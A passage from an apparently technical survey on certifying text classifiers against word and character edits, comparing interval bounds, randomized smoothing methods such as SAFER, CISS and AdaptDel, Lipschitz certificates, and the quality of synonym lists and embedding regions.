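After certified training, certified accuracy hardly depends on the number of substitutions allowed. Intervals can't account for this limit because the boxes cover every word changing at once. In the fourth row, training shifts from linear relaxation to intervals during the first ten passes, and the last fifteen use intervals alone. The network therefore trains against unlimited substitutions, whatever limit the specification sets. When Xu and colleagues trained for a single substitution and kept linear relaxation throughout, however, certified accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.9% as the limit rose.

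Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked their networks. After certified training, the attack either changed the label of a review with a couple of substitutions or failed. It succeeded mostly on reviews where the network already had low confidence in the correct class. That confidence had been above 70% for only 14% of the successfully attacked reviews, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

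The stretched region that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2019 for a limited number of typos doesn't help here, because it moves each changed word $\delta$ times as far from the original. A transformer processes each position separately before attention, so the resulting intervals are $\delta$ times as wide as those for unlimited substitutions.

Robust accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy or higher than accuracy on unaltered text. It therefore lies between 77.4% and 78.5% for the network in the fourth row, and between 38.7% and 82.0% for the ordinary network. So after certified training, certified accuracy is close to robust accuracy, even if no attack has been run to measure the gap. The 0.8-point advantage over training with intervals alone may come partly from the verification method, because Xu and colleagues also verified the better network with the tighter method.

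### Edits that change the length

Insertions and deletions need a different kind of proof because they change the positions of later words, and a transformer adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Deleting a word moves every later word one place to the left. In "to the", for example, the vector for "the" is $t_2 + p_2$, where $t_2$ is the token's embedding and $p_2$ is the vector for the second position. If "to" is deleted, the vector for "the" should be $t_2 + p_1$.

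Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, handle this with a verifier called ARC-Tran. It keeps the token and its position separate and carries separate intervals for each combination of position in the new text, position in the original, and edits made so far. This only works if the network's state at each step depends on the previous state alone. Attention seems to break this condition, because the softmax involves all the tokens at once, but it can take the form of a running average. For scores $s_i$ and values $v_i$,

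$$f_i = f_{i-1} + \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\,(v_i - f_{i-1}), \qquad g_i = \log\!\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big)$$

with $f_1 = v_1$, $g_1 = s_1$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. After the last token, $f_n$ is the head's output. In the two-token example, this formula gives $1 + a(x-1)$, where $a$ is the second attention weight, and interval arithmetic on that expression was exact. ARC-Tran also computes intervals for the mirror-image formula, which starts from $v_i$, and keeps the overlap of the two.

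The experiment used SST-2 and a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, and allowed up to two word duplications and two synonym substitutions. Certified training with ARC-Tran raised certified accuracy from 9.1% to 64.8%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell only from 79.9% to 79.2%. Checking every allowed rewrite gave a robust accuracy of 72.7%, so the verifier failed to certify about eight points of real robustness. A network trained on attacks reached 71.2% on the same check but only 14.2% certified accuracy. Compared with training on attacks, certified training made this classifier much easier to verify but only slightly more robust. ARC-Tran can also represent deletions, but the experiment didn't include any.

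### Pre-trained embeddings and pre-trained models

Moving the vectors of related words closer together before training a classifier makes its robustness easier to prove. Huang and colleagues used word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. With these vectors, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples for an ordinarily trained network when one substitution was allowed.

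Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) build their method on this idea in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*. They first train an embedding table on pairs of words. For two words at distance $d$, the loss is $\alpha d$ if they are related and $\max(0, m-d)$ if they are not, which draws related words together and keeps unrelated ones at least $m$ apart. They then freeze the table, train a transformer on top of it in the ordinary way, and use zonotopes to find the largest radius within which all the words can move without changing the label. If that radius exceeds the distance from each word to its related terms, the certificate covers every combination of those terms. The radius studies in the previous section did not compare the radius with word distances.

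One of their tasks was to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After pre-training, the vectors for "male" and "female" differed by at most 0.0003 in any entry. A classifier with eight transformer blocks was 88% accurate, and the verifier certified 100% of the sentences. With ten blocks, accuracy was the same, but the verifier certified 20%. A three-block classifier of toxic comments was 91% accurate, and the verifier certified 75% of the sentences. The plots show 20 sentences for each model, and even 20 successes out of 20 random sentences are compatible with a true share of about 86%.

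These certificates are easier to obtain because the embedding has almost erased the difference between the words. Erasing it is the aim when gender shouldn't affect a prediction, but is more troublesome for toxic comments, where one of the listed pairs is "gay" and a vulgar word. A filter that treats the two alike could flag harmless messages and still be certified.

Chen and colleagues left out BERT because they considered its verification intractable. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, trained BERT-base, a pre-trained model with 12 blocks. They added a penalty to the loss based on an upper bound on how sensitive each attention output can be to each input entry. On IMDB, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.1% to 91.9%, while accuracy under three attacks rose from 10.3% to 85.3%, from 5.8% to 72.9% and from 5.3% to 78.3%. Each training pass took 4.52 minutes instead of 4.48.

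Those main results are attacked accuracies, not certified ones. The penalty bounds the output of each attention layer, but doesn't by itself bound the classifier's margin. In the typo experiment, the attacked accuracy was 74.9% when the true figure was 25.8%. IMDB reviews have far too many possible rewrites to check them all.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

In the synonym experiments of Huang and colleagues, most of the accuracy lost in certified training seems to come from making the robustness provable with intervals, rather than from the perturbation set itself. Adversarial training gave 85.0% accuracy on unaltered sentences and 74.6% when all rewrites were counted, while certified training gave 81.7% and 76.5%. A network can therefore have nearly the same robustness without losing accuracy. There is no such comparison for typos in film sentences, because adversarial training produced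 much less robust networks there. Some of the accuracy loss from typos may be unavoidable, since a typo can turn one word into another, such as "your" into "tour".

The choice of substitutes still matters. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by chains of substitutes as one word, but this would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They also trained against every listed neighbour of a word, although their tests allowed only those that a language model scored as plausible in context. The network may therefore have lost distinctions that it could have kept under the tests.

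Certified training can also reward a network for relying on words that have no substitutes. To limit this, Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside the vocabulary of their synonym source. But 24,389 words within the vocabulary have no substitutes either, so a network could still gain certified accuracy by relying on them, even though a real attacker could change them.

Loose bounds probably account for another part of the loss. Jia and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same reviews with the same substitutes. It reached 63.0% certified and 64.7% attacked accuracy, about ten points below the convolutional network on both measures, although the two had been almost equally fragile after ordinary training. A recurrent network applies many operations in sequence, so interval errors can grow larger. Attacked accuracy was lower too, so the network itself was worse, apart from any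 weakness in the proof. The recurrent network may also be harder to train this way.

Some results suggest that the optimisation itself fails to find the best weights. The certified convolutional network reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews, less than the ordinary network achieved on reviews it had never seen. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help, so limited capacity probably isn't the cause. Xu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, that using linear relaxation early in training cut the error on unaltered images from 57.95% to 53.71% and the verified error from 69.56% to 66.62%. The perturbation set was the same for both networks, and both finished training on intervals and were tested with intervals. The improvement therefore came from better optimisation.

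The transformer results show how hard it is to separate these causes. Training for one substitution with linear relaxation throughout recovered only 0.7 of the 3.5 points lost on unaltered text. The number of substitutions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but loose bounds could still be, because the method used intervals for the inner layers.

### What the small models leave open

Comparing a certified network with an ordinarily trained version of itself understates how much accuracy a deployer gives up, because the deployer could use a pre-trained model instead. On IMDB, ordinary BERT has an accuracy of about 92% and the certified convolutional network 81%, a difference of about 11 points. Certified training of a pre-trained transformer might narrow this gap, but it might also destroy much of what pre-training contributed. The text experiments with the certified loss used shallow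 convolutional and recurrent networks, simple models over word vectors, or one-layer transformers.

Depth could make the trade-off much worse. Chen and colleagues lost most of their certificates between eight and ten blocks, but they had prepared only the embeddings for verification. A loss that covers all the layers might keep the intervals narrow through 12 blocks, but it would also increase the pressure on the model to react less to its input. The transformers used by Xu and colleagues and in ARC-Tran also lacked standard layer normalisation, which is much harder to verify.

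The tasks were also easier than sorting patient messages in that positive and negative film reviews are about equally common, whereas hazards were rare among the Medicaid messages. When one class is rare, a network can lower its worst-case loss on most training texts by favouring the common label, which would make it miss more hazards.

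## Certificates from random sampling and from sensitivity limits

Two kinds of certificate avoid propagating bounds through attention layers. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote, so the proof only has to bound how far the vote can shift. The other kind uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much the classifier's output can change per edit.

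### Voting over masked copies

Smoothing began with images, where it adds Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that such noise is ill-defined for words, which come from a fixed vocabulary. RanMASK, a text method from 2021, hides most of the words instead.

Suppose a message has 20 words and each copy keeps 4 of them, chosen at random. Let $p$ be the share of all such copies that the classifier labels "urgent". An attacker now changes $d$ words. Apply the same choice of positions to the original message and to the altered one. If a copy keeps none of the changed words, the two versions are identical and get the same label. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can switch their vote, so for $n$ words with $s$ kept, the share can fall by at most

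$$\Delta_d = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

For one changed word $\Delta_1$ is 0.2, and for two $\Delta_2$ is 0.368. A label with more than half the votes wins, so "urgent" is safe against one change if $p$ is above 0.70 and against two if $p$ is above 0.868. For three changes $\Delta_3$ is 0.509, and $p$ would have to exceed 1, so this bound cannot certify them.

The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure, so extra layers don't loosen the bound. It also covers any replacement word, not only synonyms.

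Keeping only 2 of the 20 words would allow up to five changes, but two words are often too few to classify a message. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that, for RanMASK on AG News, hiding 90% of the words instead of 40% lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1% and raised the median certified number of changed words from one to five.

However, RanMASK's radii depend on a shortcut. An attacker can remove "urgent" votes only from copies that contain a changed word, so the largest possible loss is $\beta\Delta_d$, where $\beta$ is the share of "urgent" votes among those copies. Because $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks, RanMASK and its successors use $p$ instead. Certifying against one change then requires a share of only 0.625 instead of 0.70.

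The relaxed test can produce false certificates. Suppose the classifier votes "urgent" on every copy that keeps the word "chest", and on 56.25% of the others. Then $p = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5625 = 0.65$, which passes the test. If the attacker replaces "chest" with a word that makes the classifier vote "routine", the share of "urgent" votes falls to 0.45 and the label flips. The test misses this because it assumes that the changed words matter no more than average, even though attackers look for the words that matter most.

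### What sampling adds

There are only 4,845 ways to keep 4 of 20 words, so a deployer could run the classifier on all of them. For 20 of 200 words there are about $10^{27}$, so the deployer has to estimate the share $p$ from a random sample. The certificate then requires a lower confidence limit on $p$, usually the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

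If the classifier labels 720 of 1,000 copies "urgent", the estimated share is 0.72, but the 95% lower limit is about 0.696, below the 0.70 needed to certify even one change. With 2,880 of 4,000 copies, the estimate is the same, but the limit rises to about 0.708 and the system can certify one change. More model calls therefore yield more certificates from the same classifier.

At 95% confidence, the procedure may certify a message that isn't robust up to 5% of the time. Over 1,000 messages, that could mean up to 50 false certificates, compared with up to one at 99.9%. The true number is smaller when most votes are far from the threshold.

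The deployed system also votes with a finite sample. Suppose a certificate guarantees that the original label keeps a true vote share of at least 0.51 after a message is altered. A fresh vote with 1,000 copies could still go against that label about a quarter of the time. Some systems therefore run a statistical test on the two leading labels and abstain when the vote is too close, so in a clinic, a nurse would have to read those messages.

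### Synonyms: SAFER and CISS

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replaced each word with a random word from a sampling list instead of hiding it. If two synonyms have nearly the same sampling list, swapping one for the other hardly changes which random copies the system produces. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the list of word $i$ and that of any of its synonyms, as a fraction of the list. The vote shares can then shift by at most

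$$1 - \prod_i q_i$$

where the product runs over the words that may change. Their specification allows every word in a review to change at once, so the overlaps have to be almost perfect. With 100 changeable words and overlaps of 0.99, the possible shift is already 0.63, which no vote can survive.

SAFER gets such overlaps by following chains of synonyms. If a chain links 100 words or fewer, all of them share one sampling list, and swapping them doesn't affect the vote. In longer chains, each word's list contains the 100 members nearest to it. Larger lists overlap more but blur more distinctions between words. With lists of up to 20 words, a convolutional network had 88.5% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy. With up to 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with up to 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%.

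With BERT as the base classifier, SAFER reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB. Each certificate took 5,000 model calls and had at most a 1% chance of being false. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, the convolutional version reached only 24.92% certified accuracy, compared with 14.00% for interval-based training. Ye and colleagues also proved that improving their bound requires knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares.

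Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, combined smoothing with intervals in a method called CISS. A shallow encoder turns the text into a vector, and IBP limits how far any combination of synonyms can move that vector. The system then adds Gaussian noise to the vector many times and lets BERT classify the results. If the winning label has share $p$, moving the vector by a distance $r$ leaves it a share of at least

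$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The share stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For example, if the share starts at 0.9 and $\sigma = 1$, it stays above one half for movements up to 1.28. The intervals only have to cover the encoder, so BERT's depth doesn't loosen them.

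CISS certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of IMDB reviews, again with no limit on the number of substitutions. It used 30,050 samples per review at 99.9% confidence. Accuracy under a strong synonym attack was 91.72% on Yelp and 78.29% on IMDB, so the certified figures were at most two points below the true robust accuracy.

### Edits that change the length

Masking keeps the number of words fixed, so its proof doesn't cover inserted or deleted words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes words at random and classifies what remains. If the system deletes each word with probability $\psi$, it also deletes a word inserted by an attacker with probability $\psi$. When it does, the remaining text has the same distribution as if the attacker had inserted nothing. Similar reasoning gives the other two rows.

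| Attacker's edit | Lowest share for the winning label | With $\psi = 0.9$ and $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one word | $\psi p$ | 0.72 |
| Delete one word | $(p - (1-\psi))/\psi$ | 0.78 |
| Replace one word | $p - (1-\psi)$ | 0.70 |

For $r$ replacements, the lowest share is $p - 1 + \psi^r$. At a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote can certify at most six replacements, because $0.9^7$ is below one half.

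AdaptDel raises the deletion rate for long texts, so the expected number of remaining words stays about the same. A text twice as long as the average loses 95% of its words, and the limit rises from 6 replacements to 13. But an inserted word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text, and so how likely each copy length is. To allow for this, the bound is calculated as if the winning votes fell on the lengths where the attacker can do the most damage. A variant, AdaptDel+, uses training texts to choose how many words to keep in each band of lengths.

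The base classifier was RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer closely related to BERT. Each text took 1,000 model calls to predict the label and 4,000 to certify the radius, at 95% confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of certified word edits, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | Accuracy, one ordinary run | Accuracy, AdaptDel | Edits, fixed 90% rate | Edits, AdaptDel | Edits, AdaptDel+ |
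|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five classes | 69.3 | 57.0 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5 | 88.0 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0 | 97.7 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2 | 97.9 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

Smoothing works best when evidence for the label is spread throughout the text. After the system deletes nine words in ten, spam is still recognisable, but a three-star review often can't be distinguished from a four-star one.

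Certification took 1.8 to 4.1 seconds per text on one data-centre graphics processor. The thousands of calls run quickly because each copy is short. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that need less computation and tests them on random deletion with inserted words. The proxy certificates' guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs, not for each text separately.

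### Large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can also certify models whose weights are secret. *CluCERT* applies it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and its perturbation set contains every change of up to $d$ words. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The system then replaces words at random positions with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group before counting the votes.

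With 1,000 copies per input and a stated confidence of 95%, *CluCERT* achieved an average radius of 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened inputs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average radius was 1.16 for *CluCERT* and 0.80 for RanMASK. *CluCERT* was about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill in the hidden words.

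The proof behind these radii has several gaps. It replaces the worst-case factor with $p$, the shortcut that failed in the "chest" example. It also wrongly assumes that changing a word has no effect if the system then replaces that word. The system picks the replacement from the word's synonyms, so changing "polite" to "rude" also changes the possible replacements.

The radius applies to the shortened input, but an edit to the full message could change which words are kept. The grouping step discards votes after sampling, so the remaining votes are no longer the kind of random sample the confidence limit requires. The radii are therefore better treated as estimates than as certificates. Plain masking with the full $\Delta_d$ would give a valid certificate for the same model, probably with smaller radii.

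### A limit on sensitivity

A Lipschitz certificate relies on a proof that one edit can change the margin between two classes by at most $G$, so it needs no sampling. A text with margin $m$ keeps its label under any number of edits below $m/G$. For example, if the margin is 2.7 and $G$ is 1, two edits cannot change the label.

Ordinary Lipschitz constants rely on distances between vectors of fixed length, but texts vary in length. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) instead use the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, which is two for "cat" and "carts". Between layers, the network handles sequences of vectors, so they use a related distance that aligns two sequences and adds up the differences between paired vectors. A vector without a partner adds its own norm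 to the total.

The classifier is a convolutional network that reads single characters, and the limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for its parts:

$$G = \|w_y - w_{\hat y}\|_r \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{l} M(\mathcal{K}^{(i)}) \cdot M(E)$$

The factor $M(E)$ is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings. It equals the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer $\mathcal{K}^{(i)}$ applies a weight matrix at each position of a sliding window. One character appears in several windows, so $M(\mathcal{K}^{(i)})$ is the sum of the sizes of those matrices. The first factor measures how differently the last layer weighs the two classes.

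After ordinary training on SST-2, this limit was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the norm, and no predictions could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its own limit during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. They also tried adding a penalty on $G$ to the loss. One network trained with the penalty reached 55.7% certified accuracy, compared with 7.3% from dividing, but only because it gave nearly every sentence the same label.

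The table shows the best certified result, in percent, on each dataset for one and two character edits. The exact figure for one edit comes from trying every version of the text with one edit.

| Dataset | Certified, one edit | Exact, one edit | Certified, two edits | Attacked, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38.8 | 62.1 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| SST-2 | 18.7 | 45.2 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 31.4 | 67.4 | 6.8 | 52.2 |
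| Fake news (50 articles) | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

For a single edit, exhaustive search gives a better answer than the certificate, but it took 29 seconds per text on AG News, compared with 0.01 seconds for the certificate. For two edits, exhaustive search ran out of time, and only the certificate gave a guaranteed figure.

The bound is loose on three of the four datasets but tight on the long fake-news articles. Within AG News and SST-2, longer texts were also easier to certify. One likely reason is that the network adds up evidence from every position, so the margin can grow with text length while the effect of one edit stays bounded.

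The networks in these experiments had a single convolutional layer. The theorem covers deeper networks, but not transformers. A single edit can make a tokeniser regroup several characters, and transformers that avoid this by reading single characters classify poorly. Attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant in general, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The function $x^2$ has none either, since its slope grows without limit as $x$ grows. The October 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* still describes this work as a first step for text.

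### What each guarantee covers

A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and applies to the network itself. If the proof and the arithmetic are correct, no allowed edit changes the label. The deployer still needs to run the network only once per message. The same is true of certificates from intervals and linear relaxation.

A smoothing certificate holds with a stated confidence and covers the voting system, not a single run of the model inside it. On IMDB, Ye and colleagues cut the accuracy of ordinary BERT from 91% to 20.1% with a word-substitution attack, but certified 87.35% accuracy for their BERT-based vote. If a clinic certified the vote and then ran the base model once per message to save time, the certificate would not apply.

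Smoothing can, however, be applied to any classifier. None of the deterministic methods has produced useful certificates for a model like RoBERTa, whereas AdaptDel+ certified an average of 12 word edits for spam detection. Lipschitz certificates apply to much simpler networks, but each takes one forward pass and cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample. How much the sampling risk matters depends on the claim a safety case has to support.

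### Percentages with different perturbation sets

SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB is not directly comparable with CISS's 76.45%, because the two results used different synonym lists. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFER on the list that Jia and colleagues compiled in 2019, its certified accuracy was 69.20%, about seven points below CISS.

The longer chains in that list, which link even "good" to "bad", probably explain most of the drop, because a sampling list of 100 words can't make all the words in such a chain interchangeable. The stricter confidence level may also have contributed.

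Interval-based training shows the same sensitivity. The table gives certified accuracy on IMDB in percent. Only figures in the same row use the same perturbation set.

| Allowed synonyms | Interval training, convolutional network | SAFER with BERT | CISS with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 list, filtered by a language model for plausibility | 74.2 | not tested | not tested |
| 2019 list without the filter | 68.60 | 69.20 | 76.45 |
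| SAFER's own list | 79.74 | 87.35 | not tested |

Even within a row, the entries use different networks as well as different certification methods. On SAFER's own list, its lead over interval training falls from 7.6 points to 1.4 when both use a convolutional network.

AdaptDel and the Lipschitz method also measure certified radii in different units. AdaptDel counts edits to whole words, and a replacement can be any string of characters, while the Lipschitz method counts edits to single characters. One character edit can amount to two word edits, for instance when a new space splits a word in two. An AdaptDel certificate for two word edits therefore covers any one-character edit, but a certificate for two character edits doesn't cover replacing "mild" with "severe".

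## Whether the certified region contains the right sentences

A correct proof is of little use to a clinic if it covers the wrong perturbation set. The set can leave out rewordings that patients actually write, so the certificate doesn't cover them. It can also include texts that should have a different label. A verifier can't detect either error because it takes the set as given. Evidence that the set is right has to come from people reading the sentences, or from tests on sentences that weren't used to build the set.

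### Building a synonym list

Most certificates for word substitutions rely on lists that a program compiles from word vectors. Vectors trained only on context place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting therefore adjusts the vectors to move known synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. For each word, Jia and colleagues took up to eight nearest neighbours within a set distance in a counter-fitted space. They adapted this procedure from a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

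A language model then filters the list for each sentence, rejecting a swap if it makes the text much less probable. In the 2018 attack, the filter evaluated each swap in the text as altered so far. One swap could therefore affect which others were allowed, and a word could change several times and drift from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues evaluate every swap against the original sentence and allow only one per position, which gives the verifier a fixed set of swaps to check.

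This filter tests whether a sentence is plausible, not whether it keeps its original meaning. For example, "the pain is mild" and "the pain is severe" are both plausible. The filter also tests swaps one at a time, so it doesn't check their combined effect.

### From "good" to "bad" in small steps

Even after counter-fitting, neighbours are not always synonyms. In the lists of Jia and colleagues, chains of neighbours connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good" and "bad". A certificate for a single text covers only replacements of each original word by its direct neighbours, not by words further along a chain.

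The chains still limit how many texts can be certified. Replacing the last word of "The film was good" with each word on a chain from "good" to "bad" gives a series of sentences. If all of them had certificates, each would get the same label as the next, so "The film was good" and "The film was bad" would get the same label. If a classifier labels those two differently, at least one sentence in the series cannot be certified, however tight the verifier is. The language model prevents this only if it rules out one of the chain's substitutions in this context.

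### What the lists contain

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that an attack had changed in news texts and retrieved 30 candidate substitutes for each from three sources that common attacks use. They compared the candidates with WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind.

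| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, another sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT's guesses with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT's guesses with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Synonyms taken straight from WordNet can still be wrong, because a program can pick the wrong sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a fair replacement, but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps made by an attack that uses WordNet and found that about 20% matched the sense in the sentence, while 75% came from a different sense.

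These figures probably make the lists used for certificates look worse than they are. Jia and colleagues use at most eight neighbours, all within a distance limit, and the closest neighbours are the most likely to be synonyms. The substitutions also need to preserve only the correct label, not the exact meaning. "Made" and "delivered" are not synonyms in WordNet, but replacing the first with the second in a film review leaves the reviewer's opinion intact.

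### What human readers say

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a study in which crowdworkers judged whether word swaps made by several attacks preserved meaning. For every attack, the crowdworkers tended to disagree that the swaps preserved meaning, whether they saw the two words alone or in context.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) describes a test closer to what a certificate needs. Annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap in 100 cases where an attack had succeeded. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences and for 71% of the reworded sentences the attack had found vulnerable. These cases are not a random sample of the list, because an attack searches for swaps that change the classifier's output, and some of those do so because they change the meaning. But a certificate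 has to cover every rewrite in the set, including the ones an attack would find.

When people judge whether a rewritten text is acceptable, the wording of the question matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) notes that many studies ask only how similar the two texts are. It recommends asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, and accepting a rewrite only if the average rating is at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

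For a classifier, it is better still to ask whether a word swap changes the correct label, because the same swap can be harmless in one task and not in another. Changing "good" to "best" leaves a film review positive, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. In a message to a doctor, replacing "pain" with "discomfort" might change how quickly a nurse should respond. A list of swaps that readers have approved for film reviews therefore needs a new check before a clinic uses it.

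### Regions around sentence vectors

Some verifiers work with regions of embedding space instead of lists. Each sentence is represented by a vector in this space, but most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and no known procedure recovers the sentences that fall inside a region. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap and offer ways to measure it.

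In their system, a pre-trained transformer turns a sentence into one vector, and a small two-layer network classifies the vector. They verify only the small network. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of this study, explained that verifiers could not handle even BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. It also warned that small balls around sentence vectors would give a "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless result", because such balls were unlikely to contain any new sentence.

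The 2025 study tested this on two datasets. One has 6,800 sentences, half of them questions about whether the speaker is a robot, which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The other has 2,917 questions, including 1,417 medical questions that a chatbot might need to avoid answering. The small networks were about 94% accurate on both.

Casadio and colleagues drew several kinds of region around the training sentences of the class the classifier was meant to detect. Some were fixed-size cubes around each sentence, and others were boxes around a sentence and several automatic rewrites of it, rotated to fit the points closely. They then generated many more rewrites and counted how many fell inside a region. For networks with ordinary training, the table gives the percentage of regions that a verifier could prove and the percentage of rewrites that the regions contained.

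| Region | Medical, proved | Medical, rewrites inside | Robot, proved | Robot, rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, 0.005 to each side | 97.9 | 0.09 | 88.7 | 1.95 |
| Cubes, 0.05 to each side | 5.0 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Boxes around rewrites | 50.1 | 28.7 | 1.8 | 47.7 |
| One box for the whole class, trimmed | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 |

The small cubes had the best verification results but gave the least useful guarantee. On the medical data, the verifier proved almost all of them, but together they contained only 10 of 11,209 rewrites. Cubes ten times wider contained more than a quarter of the rewrites, but the verifier could prove almost none of them. The boxes did better because of their shape as well as their size. Boxes drawn around versions with typos had slightly less volume on average than the larger cubes, but the verifier proved 40% of these boxes, compared with 5%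 of the larger cubes.

Training the network against attacks inside the boxes and using a complete verifier raised the proved share to 82% for the medical boxes and 45% for the robot boxes. This training lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset.

### How new the rewrites were

The rewrite columns count every rewrite that falls inside a region, whether or not the verifier proved that region. For the robot questions, the boxes contained 47.7% of the rewrites, but the verifier had proved only 1.8% of the boxes, so the guarantee covered far fewer rewrites.

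The rewrites were also easier to capture in a certified region than real rewordings would be. For the robot questions, the rewrites had typos, repeated or missing words, or changes of tense and word order, but no full rephrasings. All of them came from sentences in the training data. Another person's question about the same thing might fall outside that region.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues included full rephrasings by Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. The best network had proofs for 73.5% of the medical boxes, and these contained 70.6% of 15,530 rewrites. For the robot questions, the figures were 21.9% of the boxes and 21.7% of 44,013 rewrites. Both rewrite totals exactly match the numbers generated to build the boxes, so the boxes appear to have been tested on the same sentences used to build them. Since a box always contains the points it was drawn around, that would explain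 why the percentages are so close. It would also mean that the experiment doesn't measure coverage of new sentences.

### Wrong sentences inside the boxes

Any mistakes in the rewrites that define a box carry over into the box. Two annotators compared 290 rewrites with their originals. One judged that the label was still correct for 78% of Vicuna's rewrites of the robot questions, and the other judged that it was for 70%. For Vicuna's rewrites of the medical questions, the figures were 88% and 74%. For typos and simple word edits, they were higher, at 85% to 98%. The annotators often disagreed about which rewrites were faulty. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

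One pair shows that a rewrite can have a similar meaning to the original but not keep its label. The original asks whether the chatbot is a computer or a human if computers can have emotions, while the rewrite asks whether a computer with feelings is "a machine or a person". Both annotators found the meanings similar but judged that the original label did not apply to the rewrite, presumably because it no longer asks about the chatbot.

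If a fifth of the rewrites have the wrong label and the errors are independent, about two thirds of the boxes built from five rewrites contain at least one mislabelled rewrite. Casadio and colleagues filtered out rewrites whose vectors pointed in a different direction from the original's, which removed a third of Vicuna's versions of the robot questions. But this filter relies on the embedding, so it can't remove a rewrite that the embedding wrongly places near the original.

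The errors can also affect the classifier, because it trains on the boxes. With the smallest embedding model, training on unfiltered boxes raised the share of robot questions caught from 91.3% to 98.6%, but lowered the share of flagged sentences that were robot questions from 95.7% to 85.0%. With the largest embedding model, the second share fell from 96.7% to 60.2%.

Casadio and colleagues also looked for sentences of the opposite class inside the proved boxes. None of the medical boxes contained one, but 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes did. The verifier had proved only about 744 of those 3,400, so the rate among proved boxes is about 0.4%, which is still low. The test used rewrites of sentences labelled as unrelated, so it could find only errors that resembled those rewrites. It could not detect a faulty rewrite that had helped to define a box.

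### Checking that the listed words are inside

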